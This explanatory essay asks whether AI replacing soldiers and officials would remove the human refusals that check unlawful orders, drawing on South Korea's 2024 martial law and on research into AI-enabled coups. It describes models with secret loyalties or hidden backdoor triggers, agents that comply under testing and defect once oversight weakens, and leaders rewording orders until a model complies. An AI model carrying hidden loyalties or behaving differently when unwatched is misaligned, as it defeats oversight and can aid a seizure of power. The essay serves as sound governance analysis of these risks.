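The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding text remained open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and the campaign group Stop Killer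 Robots complained that the agreement set out no clear route to a binding treaty. The experts can make progress on definitions, but the states that blocked negotiations this year can block them again in 2028.

Supporters could negotiate outside the 1980 convention. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. At least 35 of them must be outside the convention, which has only 128 parties. The supporters could proceed without the objectors, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel joined neither ban. A treaty of this kind can also lose members when they feel threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty.

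## What happens to the checks on a leader when software replaces subordinates

A government can leave a treaty or ignore its own directives, and the people who receive its orders may then be the last ones able to stop an unlawful order. An order to clear a parliament passes through generals, military lawyers, drivers and the soldiers at the door. Any of them may question it, carry it out slowly, report it or refuse. Software that takes over their work could remove this check, even if nobody bought the software for that purpose.

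### The duty to refuse

American troops have a narrow duty to disobey orders. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, excerpted in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), requires them to refuse "clearly illegal orders to commit law of war violations", such as firing on shipwrecked sailors. They may presume that other orders are lawful unless they know otherwise. War on the Rocks' *Guardians or Guardrails?* traces this presumption to the High Command Case, in which an American tribunal tried German generals after the Second World War.

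Heavier penalties support the duty to obey. In wartime, wilfully disobeying an officer's lawful command can carry the death penalty. But as Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, points out, the military code has no offence of failing to disobey an unlawful order. A soldier who obeys one is liable only for the crime he then commits. Even then he has a defence, unless he knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. A soldier who refuses may face a court-martial, where a judge decides afterwards whether he was right. Lawyers therefore advise troops to ask for clarification before they disobey, according to 6abc's *Can military members refuse orders?*

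Most orders in a seizure of power would be less plainly criminal than an order to shoot shipwreck survivors. Ghiotto (2025) considers a president who orders Navy commandos to kill a political rival. The president could claim that the constitution or Congress had given him the authority, and Ghiotto argues that service members lack the tools to judge such a claim. Military lawyers could help them, but Hegseth dismissed the senior lawyers of the Army and Air Force in February 2025, saying they would be "roadblocks".

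Objections also do not always stop an operation. Maurer writes that American forces carried out at least 35 strikes on boats suspected of drug smuggling in 2025, although senior military lawyers objected and most outside experts thought the strikes were illegal. The head of the regional command, who had expressed reservations, retired early.

### When troops held back

On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of the National Assembly, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* calls this an attempted self-coup, in which a sitting leader uses illegal means to paralyse other state institutions.

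Several officers slowed Yoon down. A colonel at the command that controls Seoul's airspace repeatedly refused to clear helicopters carrying special forces, which delayed them by about 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, one of the officers praised in I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, later testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. Lawmakers climbed the walls, gathered in the chamber and voted to end martial law, which Yoon lifted about six hours after declaring it. Citizens also helped by blocking the troops.

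Refusal came closer to deciding the outcome in Moscow in August 1991. Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's assault unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering behind a large crowd, and the coup collapsed within a day. Like the Koreans, the officers needed only to hold back for a few hours, not to defeat anyone.

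People in uniform also carry out coups. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of Chile, where the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973, six months after his coalition increased its share of the vote to 44 percent. The army's commander, Carlos Prats, opposed a coup but resigned under pressure from other officers less than three weeks before the coup. Plotters in a human army have to win over or remove people like Prats, and each attempt takes time and may alert the government.

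### How AI could reduce the number of people a leader needs

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a small group seize power with much less of this cooperation. Davidson works at Forethought, a research institute. AXRP interviewed him about the paper in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which begins with how people stage a coup without AI.

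Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force and officials to run the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this dependence restrains a government. If the government does too much harm to the people its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or let someone else do so. They can also refuse particular orders.

AI that does military work would reduce the number of people who must go along with a leader's plot. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, each with an independent 10 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. All 20 will go along about 12 percent of the time. If software replaces 17 of them, the remaining three will all go along about 73 percent of the time. Real officers watch each other, so their choices aren't independent. One refusal may encourage more, or everyone may wait for somebody else to refuse first.

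Adding machines does not restore the lost check. A thousand drones that run the same model will probably all respond to an order in the same way, so they are more like one subordinate than a thousand. A leader can also test an order more safely on a model than on a general, who may report the conversation. With a private copy, the leader can reword the order until the model complies. If the model refuses nine wordings out of ten, 20 independent attempts give the leader an 88 percent chance of finding one that works.

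Davidson and colleagues then consider how a head of state could openly have the machines built to follow his orders. Each purchase might look reasonable, since armed forces want weapons that obey the chain of command. But a system that obeys the lawful commander without judging his orders will also help him break the law.

The loyalty could also be secret. Someone at the developer might train a model to behave normally until it receives a certain signal, and then serve that person. Testers who don't know the signal could run the model thousands of times without triggering the hidden behaviour. Davidson and colleagues warn that if AI systems come to build their successors, a secret loyalty could pass into later models, including ones that armed forces buy years afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on automated forces, perhaps by a foreign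 enemy, could let the attacker control them, not just disable them.

Finally, a few people may control the best systems before anyone else has comparable ones, and could use them to plan a coup, break into networks or design weapons. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that governments have little oversight of the AI that companies use internally, so such a group could work quickly and in secret.

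Nobody has seized a state by replacing subordinates with AI, so the case that a leader could do so rests on argument and historical analogy. Some steps in the argument have more support than others. The history of coups shows that leaders depend on cooperation, and in 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models with hidden triggers that survived standard safety training. There is no comparable evidence that AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials a coup requires.

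*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) provides a useful test for such claims. Concentrated power does not by itself show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow, so anyone who predicts either has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues offer an explanation of why refusal by soldiers would fail. It is less clear why courts, strikes and elections would also fail, especially in a country where most of the armed forces are still human.

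### Objections to the argument

Armed forces will need many people for a long time. Drones need mechanics, fuel and ammunition, and most of the military AI now in use advises people instead of replacing them. But a coup may require very few troops. Yoon sent several hundred soldiers to the Assembly, and if machines had done their work, the mechanics at a distant base might have learned of it only afterwards. The rest of the army could still intervene if its officers were willing to fight. The risk therefore depends more on how many units near the capital can operate without crews than on how much of the whole force is automated.

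Rival institutions will have AI as well. A legislature could use it to detect a plot, and a court could use it to prepare a ruling in minutes, but neither could use it to clear armed drones from a street. A separate police force or another branch of the armed forces would be a stronger obstacle, though less so if its software came from the same supplier and contained the same secret loyalty.

A leader would also have reason to fear his own machines. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter observed that a leader using AI to seize power would have to trust it to hand that power to him, with few humans left to control the AI. That might deter a careful plotter, though probably not a desperate one. If his trust proved misplaced, the AI would end up controlling the country.

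Machines can log every instruction, while a spoken order may leave no record except in people's memories. Much of the case against Yoon came from officers who testified about what he and his commanders had told them. A reliable log would make such orders harder to deny, which might discourage a leader from giving them. But someone outside the leader's control would have to read the log and act on it within hours to stop a coup that lasts only six.

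The hardest objection is that a machine able to refuse a would-be dictator can also refuse an elected government. South Korea has been debating a similar question about human soldiers. Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back and nine other lawmakers proposed requiring soldiers to follow only "legitimate orders" and letting them refuse clearly unlawful ones without harm to their careers, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*. Yoo Yongwon, an opposition lawmaker, worried that this would weaken the system of command (The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Yongwon Warns Amendment Allowing Soldiers to Refuse Illegal Orders Could Undermine*). By June 2026 the ministry was considering having soldiers first raise an objection so that the order's legality could be assessed, according to Asia News Network's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful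 orders?* (2026).

A soldier who wrongly refuses an order removes one person from an operation, while a model that wrongly refuses could simultaneously stop every unit that uses it. An enemy might try to cause this by feeding the model false evidence that an order was illegal. And if a supplier decided what the model refuses, an unelected company would control part of the check on the leader.

### Law-following AI

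*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for want them to break it. The agents would have legal duties, as people do, but not a person's rights. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any government power.

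The Korean case shows how hard that would be. The martial law decree banned the National Assembly's activities, so an agent that treated the decree as law would have helped keep lawmakers out. But the South Korean constitution gives a president no power to suspend the Assembly under martial law, and it requires him to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it. To act correctly, the agent would have had to put the constitution above the decree and reject its own government's reading of the law.

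Such an agent could defer to the government's lawyers, but a leader can appoint lawyers who agree with him. If it relies on its own interpretation of the law instead, it exercises a power that no voter or court gave it. A narrower rule might work better, under which the agent waits for a court ruling before carrying out an order to use force against a legislature, a court or the country's own citizens. People would sometimes die because of the delay, for example when gunmen had taken over a government building, but the country could still defend itself against a foreign attack.

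Some American laws would also be poor guides for an AI agent that interprets them literally. The military offence of sedition requires a person to act "in concert with any other person", and federal law makes it a crime to bring "troops or armed men" to a polling place. An officer who used only machines might not break either law as written, although other laws would probably apply.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds legal precedents for giving duties to entities that are not full legal persons, but sees technical obstacles to keeping an agent obedient. An agent might comply during testing and stop once oversight weakens. Whoever can retrain or replace the model could also remove the restraint. In a military system, that would be the supplier or the defence ministry, and a leader who controls the ministry could order a version without the restraint.

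### Approval by more than one person

A second approval checks a leader only if it comes from someone the leader can't dismiss. Nuclear launch crews already need two people to turn their keys, but both answer to the president. In July 2025, South Korea adopted a rule that requires approval from outside the chain of command. Its amended Martial Law Act bars soldiers and police from entering the National Assembly without the Speaker's approval, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025). Human soldiers could still break this rule, but engineers could program an uncrewed vehicle not to enter the grounds without the Speaker's digital key.

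A wider version would split the authority among several keyholders, such as a minister, a judge and the leaders of the main parties. Suppose there are five keyholders, and a leader has a 20 percent chance of persuading or coercing each one. Each also has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when a genuine order needs approval.

| Keys required | Chance that the leader obtains enough | Chance that a genuine order fails |
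|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five keys looks like a good compromise if the keyholders decide independently, which is the assumption behind the figures. If the leader appointed all five, he might be able to persuade them with the same argument. Five keyholders would also be too slow for a ship's missile defences or a nuclear response, so the check is much better suited to slower, domestic uses of force.

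The engineers who administer the lock could switch it off, and so could anyone able to issue new keys. If all of these people work for the defence ministry, the ministry can bypass the Speaker or judge. The legislature or court therefore has to hold its own key and employ people who can check that the lock still works.

### Independent audit and divided control

An independent auditor would read the instructions people give to military AI and look for orders aimed at rivals, courts or voters. To find a secret loyalty, the auditor would also need access to the training data and the model itself, because the loyalty might never appear in a recorded instruction. Companies would have to give the auditor access to the systems they use internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* reports that governments currently see little of these systems.

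A leader can stop an audit by dismissing the auditor or cutting off access. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, including the Pentagon's. Congress could require the Pentagon to copy each log entry immediately to an office that answers to Congress or the courts, so that dismissing one official would not hide the record. But the copies would give foreign spies a second place to steal military secrets from, and a system administrator could still interrupt the copying, so the receiving office would have to treat any interruption as an alarm.

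If control were divided, no one model, company or official could direct enough force to take over the state. The armed services might buy from different suppliers, and separate teams might train the models, check them and run the networks. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend giving several independent parties access to the most powerful capabilities. Dividing control would limit the damage from one model with a secret loyalty or one stolen password, unless the suppliers' products shared an underlying model.

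Keeping systems separate would also conflict with the American plan for a joint network, which may allow one administrator to change permissions across every service. Separate systems are slower and cost more to maintain, so commanders would keep asking to merge them, usually for good military reasons.

The US president commands every service, so using different AI suppliers could restrain him only if some forces answered to somebody else. State governors normally command their own National Guard units, which could in principle run separate AI systems. But under the Insurrection Act the president can call those units into federal service, and would then command their AI systems as well.
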